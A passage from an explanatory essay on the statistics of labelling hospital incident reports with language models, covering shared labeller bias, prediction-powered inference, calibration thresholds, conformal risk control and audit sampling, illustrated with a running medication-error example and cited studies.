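Methods like these may also do worse on real mistakes than on artificial ones. Penquitt and colleagues tested existing error detectors on real mistakes they had found by relabelling four collections of photographs. Detectors that had performed well on artificial mistakes missed many of the real ones and raised many false alarms.

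All of these methods look for labels that depart from a pattern, so they miss a pattern that is itself wrong. With confident learning, the pattern comes from the pharmacists' labels. A language model given only the codebook has a better chance of identifying that missed doses should be "yes", because it never learned the pharmacists' habit. But it has biases from pre-training, and it won't flag a label that fits them. The network would also have to send the flagged reports to different people, because the same pharmacists would confirm the "no" for a missed dose.

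### Evidence from outside the team

A panel of medication-safety specialists from another network could expose the pharmacists' habit, if the specialists don't share it, by labelling the 1,000 test reports without seeing the existing labels or the model's answers. This would take about 33 hours at two minutes a report. The specialists would answer "yes" to about 20 missed doses that the pharmacists and the model had labelled "no", enough for someone reading through the disagreements to see what the cases had in common. A random sample of 200 reports would contain only about four such cases, which the network might dismiss as slips.

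The panel has to answer the same question as the original team. When Penquitt and colleagues had fresh annotators relabel KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%. Many of the additions were small or lay in areas that the original labels had deliberately ignored. The larger objects that the original labels had missed and nearly all the new annotators agreed on came to only 2.4% of the original total. Relabelling raised or lowered the detection models' scores but didn't change their ranking much, so a flawed test set may still be good enough for choosing a model. Relying on such a test set is less safe when one model has learned the labellers' mistakes and another hasn't, as in the missed-dose example.

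Checking labels with a different language model costs less than using a panel, but the check may be less independent. Khan and Misri had a different model check all 1,065 of their test labels, and it disagreed with 37. Laya was wrong on 40% of those items and 12% of the rest. Counting Laya as correct when it matched either answer raised its score only from 86.9% to 88.0%, so disputed labels explain few of its mistakes. The check can't rule out errors that both language models share.

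Later outcomes and other records provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the report. For example, the hospital could compare the labels for a sample of reports with electronic drug charts, which record whether a nurse gave each dose. Harm to the patient is weaker evidence, since most missed doses do no lasting damage and patients can get worse without any error. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost label by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' later health, which the label left out.

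The network can also test the model on cases with known answers. To check that their method didn't spoil correct labels, Brunello and colleagues ran it on 213 logic exercises whose answers instructors had verified. It spoiled at most 5% of them. The hospital's specialists could write 50 reports of missed doses in the style of the nurses' own and mix them with ordinary ones. If the model answered "no" to most of the invented reports, the network would know about the problem before processing the archive. Invented reports may describe missed doses more clearly than real ones do, so a good result would be less conclusive than a bad one. The specialists would also have to suspect that the model overlooks missed doses before they thought of writing such reports.

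## Totals and comparisons built on model labels

Managers usually want to know how many incidents involved a medication error and whether one hospital has more of them than another, rather than the answer for one particular report. The fourth premise, that testing reveals the errors that remain, therefore has to hold for totals and comparisons too, and an accuracy score is a poor guide to the errors in either.

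### How an accurate model gets a total wrong

A total built on model labels, like one built on expert labels, is right when misses and false alarms cancel out. Suppose the hospital's model finds 90 of the 100 medication errors in the held-out set and wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the other 900 reports. Its accuracy is 94.5%, but it flags 135 reports instead of 100. Across the archive, it flags 13% of reports, or 65,000, when the true number of medication errors is 50,000.

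Totals based on equally accurate labels can also have very different errors. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) used a language model to estimate how common each category was in 17 datasets. The model labelled about 40% of the texts correctly in each of two datasets with three categories, but its estimates were off by an average of 10.6 percentage points on one and 24.7 on the other.

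### When errors shrink a difference and when they reverse it

Suppose medication errors contributed to 12% of incidents at hospital A and 8% at hospital B, which file equally many reports. If the model misses a share *a* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *b* of the others, then

flagged share = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true share

When *a* and *b* are the same at both hospitals, the first *b* cancels out of the comparison, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.85. The difference gets smaller but keeps its direction. However, *a* may differ between the hospitals. For example, staff at hospital A might write in a terse shorthand that makes the model miss half of the medication errors there.

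| | True share | Model misses 10% at both | Model misses 50% at A, 10% at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12.0% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Hospital B | 8.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Difference (A − B) | +4.0 | +3.4 | −1.4 |

In the last column, the model is still right about 92% of reports, but the safer hospital now looks worse.

An error that is the same in every label can make an average badly wrong without distorting a comparison. Fang and colleagues simulated data in which the true slope between the specificity of students' goals and their performance was 0.50. Adding one point to every goal score gave an estimated slope of 0.49, while random errors in the scores reduced it to 0.29.

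In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic raised the log-odds of an adverse reaction by 1.0, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. Three simulated annotators then labelled the records.

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
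| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to illustrate this, so their simulation shows that it can happen, but not how often.

They also replaced the human labels in two published studies with those of eight language models. The first was a trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 American pupils, which found an effect size of 0.44 using trained raters' scores of the pupils' essays. With the models' scores, the effect size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' (0.73) gave a fairly modest effect, while the estimate closest to the original, 0.35, came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

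The second study found that Russian state television linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result. The task was much harder than the hospital's, and annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of news items. The reversals are therefore weak evidence about models that are over 90% accurate. The crowdworkers who produced the original labels may also have been wrong.

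Labelling more items narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correcting a total with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a sample of expert labels to estimate how far off the model's total is, then subtracts the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, trace the idea to a long-established technique in survey sampling. For a mean or a share, the formula is

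corrected share = model's average over all items + average of (expert label − model label) in the expert sample

A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. In the hospital's held-out set, the experts mark 10% of reports and the model flags 13.5%, so the corrected share is

13% + (10% − 13.5%) = 9.5%

The adjusted estimate is 47,500 reports, much closer to the true 50,000 than the raw count of 65,000. The experts' 10% is exactly right in this case, but nobody at the network knows that. The model flagged a slightly larger share of reports in the sample than in the archive, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many medication errors, so the formula lowers the estimate. Over many samples, the adjusted estimate would usually be closer to the truth than the experts' percentage alone.

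The 95% confidence interval is

corrected share ± 1.96 √(*v*/*n* + *w*/*N*)

Here *n* is the number of expert labels, *N* is the number of items in the archive, *v* is the variance of the difference between expert and model labels, and *w* is the variance of the model's labels. With half a million reports, the second term hardly matters. For yes/no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses *v* through the model's error rates. In this case, *v* equals the share of reports on which the model and experts disagree, minus the square of the gap between their totals. For the hospital, that is 0.055 − 0.035², or 0.054, and the interval runs from 8.1% to 10.9%. Without the model's labels, an interval this narrow would require about 1,670 expert labels.

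The method reduces the number of human labels needed, but the size of the reduction depends on the task. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. For an analysis of health insurance, they needed 5,569 with it and 6,653 without it.

A poor model can make the estimate less precise. The experts' labels alone have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so a model that disagreed with the experts on much more than 9% of reports would widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the model's labels, with a weight that approaches zero when they contain little information.

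The network can also calculate in advance how many expert labels it needs. For a margin of one percentage point, it would need about 2,100 with this model and 3,500 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this calculation and warns that researchers who treat model labels as expert labels will plan samples that are too small.

Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about the model's accuracy, but it does assume that the expert sample resembles the archive and that the model did not train on that sample. A correction based on labels the model had memorised would be too small. When labels are too scarce to set some aside for training, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) divides them into parts and uses each part to correct the predictions of a model trained on the others. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently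 more precise than reserving some labels for training.

### Why the sample needs known probabilities

The network might want half of the expert sample to come from reports the model flagged, because medication errors are so rare elsewhere. Design-based supervised learning, the method Egami and colleagues introduced, allows this if the network knows each report's probability of selection and no probability is zero. It gives every report a corrected label:

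*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/*π*)(*y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the predicted label, either the model's own answer or a prediction that also uses facts such as the ward. *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the report and 0 otherwise, *y* is the expert's label and *π* is the probability of selection. In a random sample of 1,000 from 500,000, *π* is 0.002, so each expert label counts 500 times. A false alarm gets a corrected label of 1 − 500 = −499, and a missed error gets +500. These values are meaningless for a single report, but their average over the archive is 9.5%, the same as before.

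Now suppose the experts check 500 of the 65,000 flagged reports and 500 of the 435,000 others. They would overturn about 167 flags and find about six missed errors. An analyst who ignored how the reports were chosen would compute a correction of (6 − 167)/1,000, or −16.1 points, and estimate the share of incidents involving a medication error at −3.1%, which is impossible. With the right weights, each checked report counts 130 times if it was flagged and 870 times if it was not. The correction is then −3.3 points and the estimated share is 9.7%.

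If experts picked the sampled reports because they looked interesting, weighting can't correct the sample, because nobody knows how likely each report was to be picked. If experts never check reports that the model confidently labels "no", the sample can't show what the model missed there. The correction also applies only to the archive that the sample came from, not to next year's reports.

Analysts can use the corrected labels in a regression or to compare groups. With 500 expert labels from each hospital, the corrected difference between A and B would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, just small enough to detect the true difference of 4. The network can't use the corrected labels to identify which of its 65,000 flagged reports are false alarms. Fang and colleagues list free software for both methods, including the R package dsl and the Python package ppi_py.

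The method worked well when Egami and colleagues tested it against reference labels. On a misinformation dataset, the interval from uncorrected model labels contained the true share 0.6% of the time. With 100 reference labels, the corrected interval contained it 96.2% of the time. The corrected estimate was modestly more precise than one based on those 100 labels alone, with a typical error of 4.3 points instead of 5.0.

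### When the experts are wrong too

Both methods treat the expert labels as the truth. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists overlook 30% of medication errors and never mark one that isn't there, so they mark 7% of the held-out reports. Their model flags 9.5% of the held-out reports and 9% of the archive. The corrected share is

9% + (7% − 9.5%) = 6.5%

The raw figure was one percentage point below the true 10%, and the corrected figure is 3.5 points below. If the model and the pharmacists disagreed on 55 of the held-out reports, as in the first example, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 8% and exclude the true figure.

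The correction brings the model's total in line with the experts' labels but doesn't remove the experts' bias. Over many samples, the corrected share averages 7%, whatever labels the model gives. The correction therefore helps only when the experts' total is closer to the truth than the model's, which can't be determined from the sample. Random mistakes by the experts can also distort their total, and the corrected share would then be off by the same amount on average.

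The interval is most misleading when a model copies its experts perfectly. If the pharmacists label every missed dose "no" and the model does the same and makes no other mistakes, the correction is zero. The model flags 8% of the archive, and the 95% interval runs from 7.9% to 8.1%.

Chew and Williams (2026) measured this problem in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, using simulations with 50,000 items, of which two coders checked a tenth. Estimates based on the model's or the coders' labels fell below the true effect of 1.0 by 0.41 to 0.85, even after a correction that used the coders' majority label, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Using the majority label didn't help because both coders tended to misjudge the same difficult items.

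The corrected share of "yes" items was much more accurate, with an average error below one percentage point, because the coders' misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. But its intervals were too narrow and contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time.

Chew and Williams also looked at how personal attacks in 116,000 Wikipedia comments related to whether the writer was logged in. The uncorrected estimate was off by 0.39, and correcting it with crowdworkers' labels reduced the error only to 0.33. (The "truth" in this test was an estimate from a separate panel of crowdworkers.)

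Their remedy is to have senior reviewers label a random part of the coders' sample, including some items on which the coders agree. One correction then adjusts the coders' labels to the senior reviewers' standard, and another adjusts the model's labels to the corrected coders' labels. On the Wikipedia comments, this cut the average error to 0.01. But it doesn't remove any bias the senior reviewers have. At the hospital, a senior pharmacist who also regards missed doses as a nursing matter would not correct the labels, but an independent panel might.

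### Three labellers and no reference labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, August 2026) proposes a method that uses no reference labels. It combines the answers of three or more imperfect labellers, which can be people or models. With three labellers and a yes/no question, each report has one of eight answer patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of reports where the answer is yes, and each labeller's miss rate and false-alarm rate. If the labellers err independently of each other and each does better than chance, the frequencies determine all seven unknowns.

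The method then turns each label *x* (1 or 0) into a score:

*M* = (*x* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

For a labeller who misses 10% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a "yes" becomes 1.12 and a "no" becomes −0.06. The average of these scores equals the true share. Egami and Shin combine the scores of three labellers as

*H* = *M*₁*M*₂ + *M*₁*M*₃ + *M*₂*M*₃ − 2*M*₁*M*₂*M*₃

With this combination, wrong estimates of one labeller's error rates cancel out on average. Analysts can then use *H* in place of the unknown true label.

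The Dawid–Skene algorithm also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently of one another. Egami and Shin relax this assumption by allowing mistakes to coincide because of features the analyst has recorded, such as a text's length or language. In a simulation designed to meet this weaker assumption, their method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a majority vote of the same three labellers.

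They tested the method on real data, using 1,412 online complaints about Chinese officials labelled by GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4. They estimated how an accusation of wrongdoing by prefecture officials related to whether the complaint was reported to higher authorities. Expert labels for every complaint gave an effect of −1.04. The new method gave −0.84 without any expert labels, while estimates from single models ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. Across 500 resamples, the new method's intervals contained the expert-label estimate 86.2% of the time. The rate was 98.1% for design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels, and between 15% and 57% for the single models.

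This is a good result for a method with no reference labels, but other evidence suggests that language models often share mistakes for reasons an analyst may not have recorded. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so using them may not make the condition easier to meet. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that models from different developers share confident errors, but the evidence comes from very few questions.

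These studies used multiple-choice questions, in which two models can give different wrong answers. With a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the important figure is how often labellers are wrong about the same reports. If three labellers all answered "no" for every report that mentions a missed dose and were right about everything else, 8% of reports would get three "yes" answers and 92% would get three "no" answers. The method would estimate the true share at 8% and the accuracy of all three labellers at 100%. Recording which reports mention a missed dose wouldn't help, because no labeller answers "yes" for those reports.

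With only three labellers, the data can't show whether their errors are independent. Four or more labellers allow a check, but it would miss a habit that the fourth labeller shares with the others. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and also suggest adding human annotators who can't see the other answers. The hospital couldn't count its pharmacists and the model trained on their labels as two independent labellers.

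Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if there is no limit on how labellers' mistakes can be related, their answers alone give no information about the true share. Further assumptions, such as a limit on each labeller's error rate, can narrow the true share to a range. For example, if the network knew that a model flagging 13% of reports was wrong about at most 5% of all reports, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 18%. Egami and Shin themselves advise collecting some expert labels when independence is in serious doubt.

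## Which cases to process unattended and how to audit them

The first assumption in the fifth premise is that the remaining reports resemble the ones the experts labelled. The hospital network made this likely by drawing its 1,600 reports at random, but many projects don't choose theirs that way.

### How a seed set comes to differ from the rest

Projects often label whichever cases are easiest to get. The notes in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* came from five Japanese clinics that happened to take part in a database, and three physicians had time to label only 802 of the 2,020 notes. The labelled notes came from older patients and disproportionately from particular clinics, and two clinics contributed almost nothing. The best model reached an F1 of 0.906, but all 151 test notes came from the labelled group, so the score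 is weak evidence of how well the model would do on the unlabelled notes.

Some models handle such differences better than others. About 80% of the notes mentioned COVID-19. On the test notes that didn't, a prompted commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.735 instead of 0.886, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.893 instead of 0.900. There were only 31 such notes, so this is weak evidence.

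Other projects label the items that people disagreed about. Vinjumur (2015), in *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, trained classifiers to recognise privileged emails, which a company can withhold from a lawsuit as confidential legal advice. One training set consisted mostly of emails whose labels had been disputed by reviewers or appealed, and the other had the same number of ordinary emails. When the same kind of reviewer had labelled both sets, classifiers trained on the disputed emails found significantly fewer of the privileged ones. The test had only 252 emails, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Uncertainty sampling carries a similar risk.

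Even a random sample ages, as new forms and new drugs change what nurses write.

### When medication errors become more or less common

Distribution shift can occur without any change in how people write. Suppose the model finds 90% of medication errors and wrongly flags 5% of other reports, whatever the proportion of medication errors. The table gives the results for 1,000 reports.

| True share of medication errors | Errors found | False alarms | Precision | Errors missed | "No" answers that are wrong |
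|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 92% | 40 | 6.6% |

Two in three flags are correct on the held-out set, but far fewer would be correct on a ward where only 2% of reports involve an error, so a manager who relied on the held-out figure there would be badly misled.

The model's probabilities also go out of date. If the network knows the new share, it can correct them:

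corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of the new share / odds of the old share)

When the share rises from 10% to 40%, the multiplier is 0.667/0.111, or 6. If the model gives a report a 5% probability of "yes", the corrected probability is 24%, so a "no" is 76% certain rather than 95%.

### Confidence thresholds

The network can use these probabilities to let the model label a report only when its confidence, the probability of its most likely answer, reaches a threshold. Otherwise the model passes the report to a pharmacist, which is called abstention.

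The threshold has its intended meaning only if the model is calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure this, developers sort test items into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of items in the bin and *n* is the total. Iqbal and colleagues found that this error varied more by task than by type of system. For systems not trained on the task, it was at most 2 percentage points on one set of user requests and 21 to 34 points on hate speech. Jev assigned at least 90% confidence to its labels for 45.5% of the hate-speech posts, but only 67.4% of those labels were correct. Someone who processed those posts unattended, expecting at most one error in ten, would have got about one in three.

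Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a model's confidence. It divides the model's scores by a constant, chosen on labelled items, before converting them into probabilities. For a yes/no question, this brings the stated confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy but doesn't change which reports have the lowest confidence.

Plotting the error rate against the share automated shows what each threshold would cost. Suppose the hospital's held-out set gives these results for a well-calibrated model:

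| Minimum confidence | Share automated | Wrong labels among those | Reports left for pharmacists | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 3.0% | 50,000 | 1,700 hours |
| 0.90 | 80% | 1.5% | 100,000 | 3,300 hours |
| 0.97 | 60% | 0.5% | 200,000 | 6,700 hours |

Choosing a row means deciding how many hours a correct label is worth. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions* (Tsymbalov, 2025) multiplies the share automated by the accuracy on that share. This measure is reasonable for comparing two labellers but unsuitable for choosing a threshold, because a stricter threshold never adds a correct automated label, so none can score higher than automating everything.

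A confidence threshold may also stop working when the mix of cases changes. Iqbal and colleagues imagine a bank that passes a customer's message to a person whenever its model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after an outage four in ten are. They simulated such changes by resampling test items. Jev's error rate above its threshold grew significantly more than a fine-tuned encoder's on only one of five tasks (financial sentiment, by 2.5 points). Poor calibration before the shift mattered more than the shift itself. However, the simulation changed only how common each category was, and a real outage would also change what customers write.

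They also tested a correction for cases where the new shares are unknown. It starts with a guess at the shares, uses that guess to correct every probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. This lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no clear effect on the other tasks. Recalibrating on labelled examples helped much more.

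### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold ignores whether a pharmacist would do any better. "Patient drowsy after evening medicines" gives the pharmacist as little to go on as the model. Learning to defer takes this into account by passing on a report *x* only if

*m*(*x*) > *h*(*x*) + *c*

Here *m* is the model's chance of error on that report, *h* is the pharmacist's, and *c* is the number of wrong labels we would accept to save the pharmacist's time on one report. Suppose *c* is 0.1. If the model has a 45% chance of mislabeling the report about the drowsy patient and the pharmacist has a 40% chance, the model labels it. If the chances are 30% and 5% for a long report full of drug names, the pharmacist labels it.

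Estimating *h* requires reports with both a pharmacist's answer and a separate reference label. The hospital's reference labels are the pharmacists' own answers, so the estimate would be close to zero everywhere.

### Conformal risk control

With conformal risk control, the network can set a limit on a particular kind of mistake and use labelled data to determine the threshold, instead of trusting the model's stated confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, describe it as a general framework for controlling expected losses, such as the share of relevant items missed.

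Suppose the network wants the model to miss no more than 5% of medication errors. It will accept an unattended "no" whenever the model's probability of "yes" is below some cut-off, and send every other report to a pharmacist. It sets the cut-off as follows:

1. Take labelled reports that played no part in training. The 1,000 held-out reports include 100 medication errors.
2. For each possible cut-off, count how many of the 100 fall below it. These are the misses.
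3. Choose the highest cut-off for which (misses + 1)/(100 + 1) is at most 0.05.

At most four misses are acceptable, since (4 + 1)/101 is 4.95%. The added 1 allows for the next medication error, which the model might miss. With this cut-off, the chance that a new medication error gets an unattended "no" is at most 5%, however badly calibrated the model is, though a poor model sends more reports to pharmacists.

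The guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration samples. With 100 medication errors in each sample, about 9% of samples would produce a cut-off that misses more than 8% of errors. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each ward separately, so the model could miss 2% of errors on one ward and 20% on another.

The guarantee also assumes that the new reports and the calibration reports are random draws from the same pool. A new reporting form breaks that assumption. If medication errors only become more frequent, this guarantee still holds, because it concerns the share of those errors that are missed. A guarantee about the share of all labels that are wrong would fail.

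### Confident and wrong

All of these methods depend on the labels, so they fail when the labels are biased. If the pharmacists always answer "no" to missed doses, a well-trained model becomes almost certain of "no" for such reports, and they pass even a high confidence threshold. The model also appears well calibrated on these reports, because the pharmacists labelled the held-out ones "no" too. Conformal risk control counts none of them as missed errors, because none of the 100 reports labelled as medication errors involves a missed dose.

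A stricter threshold can concentrate the problem in the unattended labels. The archive's 10,000 missed doses are 2% of all reports. If the threshold is 0.97 and the model automates 300,000 reports, the missed doses are 3.3% of the unattended labels, even though the error rate measured on the held-out set has fallen to 0.5%. The pharmacists read the 200,000 doubtful reports, but none of the missed doses are among them, so their review doesn't reveal the mistake.

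### The lawyers' precedent

Litigators have divided work this way for years. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and there may be too many to read. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label a seed set of documents, a classifier scores the rest, and the lawyers read those with high scores. *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies* (2019) describes the common protocol, in which lawyers repeatedly label more of the scored documents and retrain the classifier. Mahoney and Zhao (2019), in *Empirical Evaluations of Seed Set Selection Strategies for Predictive Coding*, compared eight ways of choosing the seed set, using documents from four real cases, and found that the choice could significantly affect precision.

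In legal document review, the documents nobody reads correspond to the hospital's unattended "no" reports. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Lawyers can estimate it by reading a random sample of those documents. This check is useful because people can overestimate how much they have found. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites a classic study in which people stopped searching when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found 20%.

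Reviewers therefore use explicit stopping rules. Some are heuristic, such as the "knee" rule, which ends the review when new relevant documents become much rarer than at the start. Others rely on a random sample. The "target" rule, for example, picks a few relevant documents at random and continues the review until it has found all of them. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) compared such rules on reviews of scientific papers for 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests.

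| Stopping rule | Relevant papers found | Papers left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Knee, early setting | 90.9% | 74.7% |
| Estimate the number of relevant papers, aim for 70% (SCAL) | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| Target of three papers | 99.9% | 48.6% |
| Target of five papers | 99.9% | 33.2% |
| Knee, late setting | 100% | 7.9% |
| Stop when the evidence settles the question | 30.9% | 85.3% |

The last rule, proposed by Fletcher and Stevenson, ends the search once a confidence interval for the test's false-positive rate lies wholly above or below 10%. Searches using it found under a third of the relevant papers, yet led to the same conclusion as the full evidence in 97% of cases. A network could also stop early if it only wants to know whether medication errors exceed 5% of incidents, but not if it wants to contact every affected patient.

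Lewis and colleagues show that average recall can fall short of the goal when reviewers follow the widely used rule of stopping as soon as estimated recall reaches it. The estimate fluctuates during the review, and reviewers tend to stop when it is too high. In the paper's simplest example, with a goal of 50% and a sample of *n* relevant documents, the average recall is about ½ × *n*/(*n* + 1), or 45% when *n* is 10. Under the corrected rule, reviewers need to find at most one more sample document before stopping, and a stricter version uses a confidence bound. The difference can matter in court, where parties have faced sanctions for missing their stated targets.

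### Reviewers' mistakes in the seed set

Cormack and Grossman tested how reviewers' mistakes affect such a system. They simulated searches for 49 topics in a collection of 567,528 documents, with feedback from reviewers who would have found only 57% of the relevant documents by reading everything. The 4% of the collection that the system showed reviewers still contained 94% of the relevant documents. On one topic, a reviewer who recognised 34% of relevant documents and another who recognised 59% produced very similar rankings. Cormack and Grossman conclude that this kind of review doesn't amplify reviewers' errors.

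But the reviewers' own decisions were no better than before. When they made the final decision, recall was 55%. Getting a second opinion when the reviewer and the system disagreed raised recall to 64%.

In *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, Webber and Pickens (2013) trained classifiers on labels from people other than the person whose judgement counted. Someone reading down the resulting ranking would have to go 25% further on average to find as many relevant documents as with a classifier trained on that person's own labels. Yes/no classification suffered more than ranking.

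These findings are compatible because the scores may stay in roughly the right order while the cut-off ends up in the wrong place, as with pharmacists who overlook some errors of every kind. Lawyers can compensate by reading further down the list, but the hospital network uses the yes/no answers directly and has nobody reading down the list. Neither study tested what happens when all the reviewers share a habit.

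### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the model labels 50,000 of the archive's reports "yes" and 450,000 "no". Checking only the "yes" reports reveals false alarms but can't establish a maximum number of missed medication errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by imagining two archives with the same "yes" reports. The "no" reports are all harmless in one archive and all medication errors in the other. Checking the "yes" reports gives the same result for both, so the audit has to include "no" reports too.

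If auditors read *n* of these at random and find no misses, then with 95% confidence the share of misses is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3/*n*. With 300 clean reports, that is just under 1%.

| "No" reports read, all correct | Upper limit on misses | Medication errors that could remain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 22,500 | 2 hours |
| 149 | 2% | 9,000 | 5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 4,500 | 10 hours |
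| 598 | 0.5% | 2,250 | 20 hours |

A limit of 1% would allow 4,500 misses, which is 9% of the archive's 50,000 medication errors. The rarer the thing that the model looks for, the larger the share of it that can be missed under the same limit. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of items are relevant and the audit shows that missed items are at most 0.5% of the collection, so the model could still have missed half of the relevant ones.

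Now suppose that 2% of the 450,000 "no" reports are medication errors, so the model has missed 9,000. A random sample of 300 should contain about six of them, usually between two and eleven, and would contain none only about once in 400 samples. Even a small audit would therefore almost certainly reveal the problem, but would give only a rough estimate of its size. If the auditors found six, the 95% interval for the total number missed would run from about 3,000 to 19,000.

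Choosing the reports more cleverly cannot greatly reduce the number of labels such proof needs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid audit that can rule out *m* misses among *N* excluded items needs a number of labels proportional to *N*/*m*, even if it chooses each report based on the previous ones. Separate guarantees for each hospital multiply the work. To show at 95% confidence that misses are below 1% at all of 20 hospitals, the network would have to read about 600 "no" reports from each and find no misses, which would take about 400 hours in total.

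The auditors also have to be right. If they shared the pharmacists' habit, they would count the model's label as correct whenever it labelled a missed dose "no". An auditor who wrongly marked 1% of the harmless reports "yes" would also distort the estimate, by adding over 4,000 nonexistent misses. Cormack and Grossman describe a 2009 evaluation of legal search systems in which reviewers wrongly marked a few of the many irrelevant documents in the sample as relevant. The best systems' estimated recall was under 20% at first and about 80% after a second reviewer settled the disputes.

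An audit sample used to improve a model can't also certify the improved version. If the developer retrains the model on the six misses, the network needs a fresh sample to test it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even a pass or fail result reveals information about where the model goes wrong.

### Which reports to draw

Auditors might prefer to choose their 300 reports from those where they expect mistakes. Suppose the model had low confidence in 20,000 of its 450,000 "no" answers, of which 4,000 were misses, and high confidence in the other 430,000, of which 5,000 were misses.

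| Sample of 300 | Unsure | Confident | Misses found, on average | Margin of error for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13 | 287 | 6 | ±7,100 |
| Stratified, half from each group | 150 | 150 | 32 | ±7,500 |
| Stratified for precision | 44 | 256 | 12 | ±6,100 |
| Risk-targeted, unsure only | 300 | 0 | 60 or more | no valid estimate |

A stratified sample draws a set number of cases from each group and weights the results by the group's size. Drawing half the sample from each group finds five times as many misses as a random sample, but estimates the total slightly less precisely because it examines fewer of the confident answers, which contribute most of the uncertainty in that estimate. Designing the sample for precision requires a rough estimate of the error rates in advance.

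Cormack and Grossman used a stratified sample to recheck the work of Roger Christman, an archivist who had classified 401,960 emails from the office of a Virginia governor. The sample contained a fixed number of emails from each type of disagreement between Christman and the search system, and the researchers weighted each email by its chance of selection. More than two years after his first review, Christman reviewed the 2,798 sampled emails again without seeing his earlier answers. He changed his decision on 901 of them.

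Risk-targeted sampling is best for correcting labels because it finds the most mistakes per hour, but it misses confident mistakes entirely. Lin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which machine labels people should check. One checks only labels whose estimated chance of error exceeds a cut-off, while another makes the chance of a check proportional to the estimated chance of error. The rules differed little in how efficiently people corrected mistakes. The proportional rule is therefore better for an audit, because it gives every report with a nonzero estimate some chance of selection, which lets auditors weight the results. That chance would still be tiny for missed doses, so the network should set aside part of every audit for a plain random sample of "no" answers.

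### Drift alarms

An audit of the archive doesn't apply to reports that arrive afterwards. Labels aren't needed to detect some warning signs, such as changes in report length, in the share of reports that fall below the confidence threshold or in the share that the model flags.

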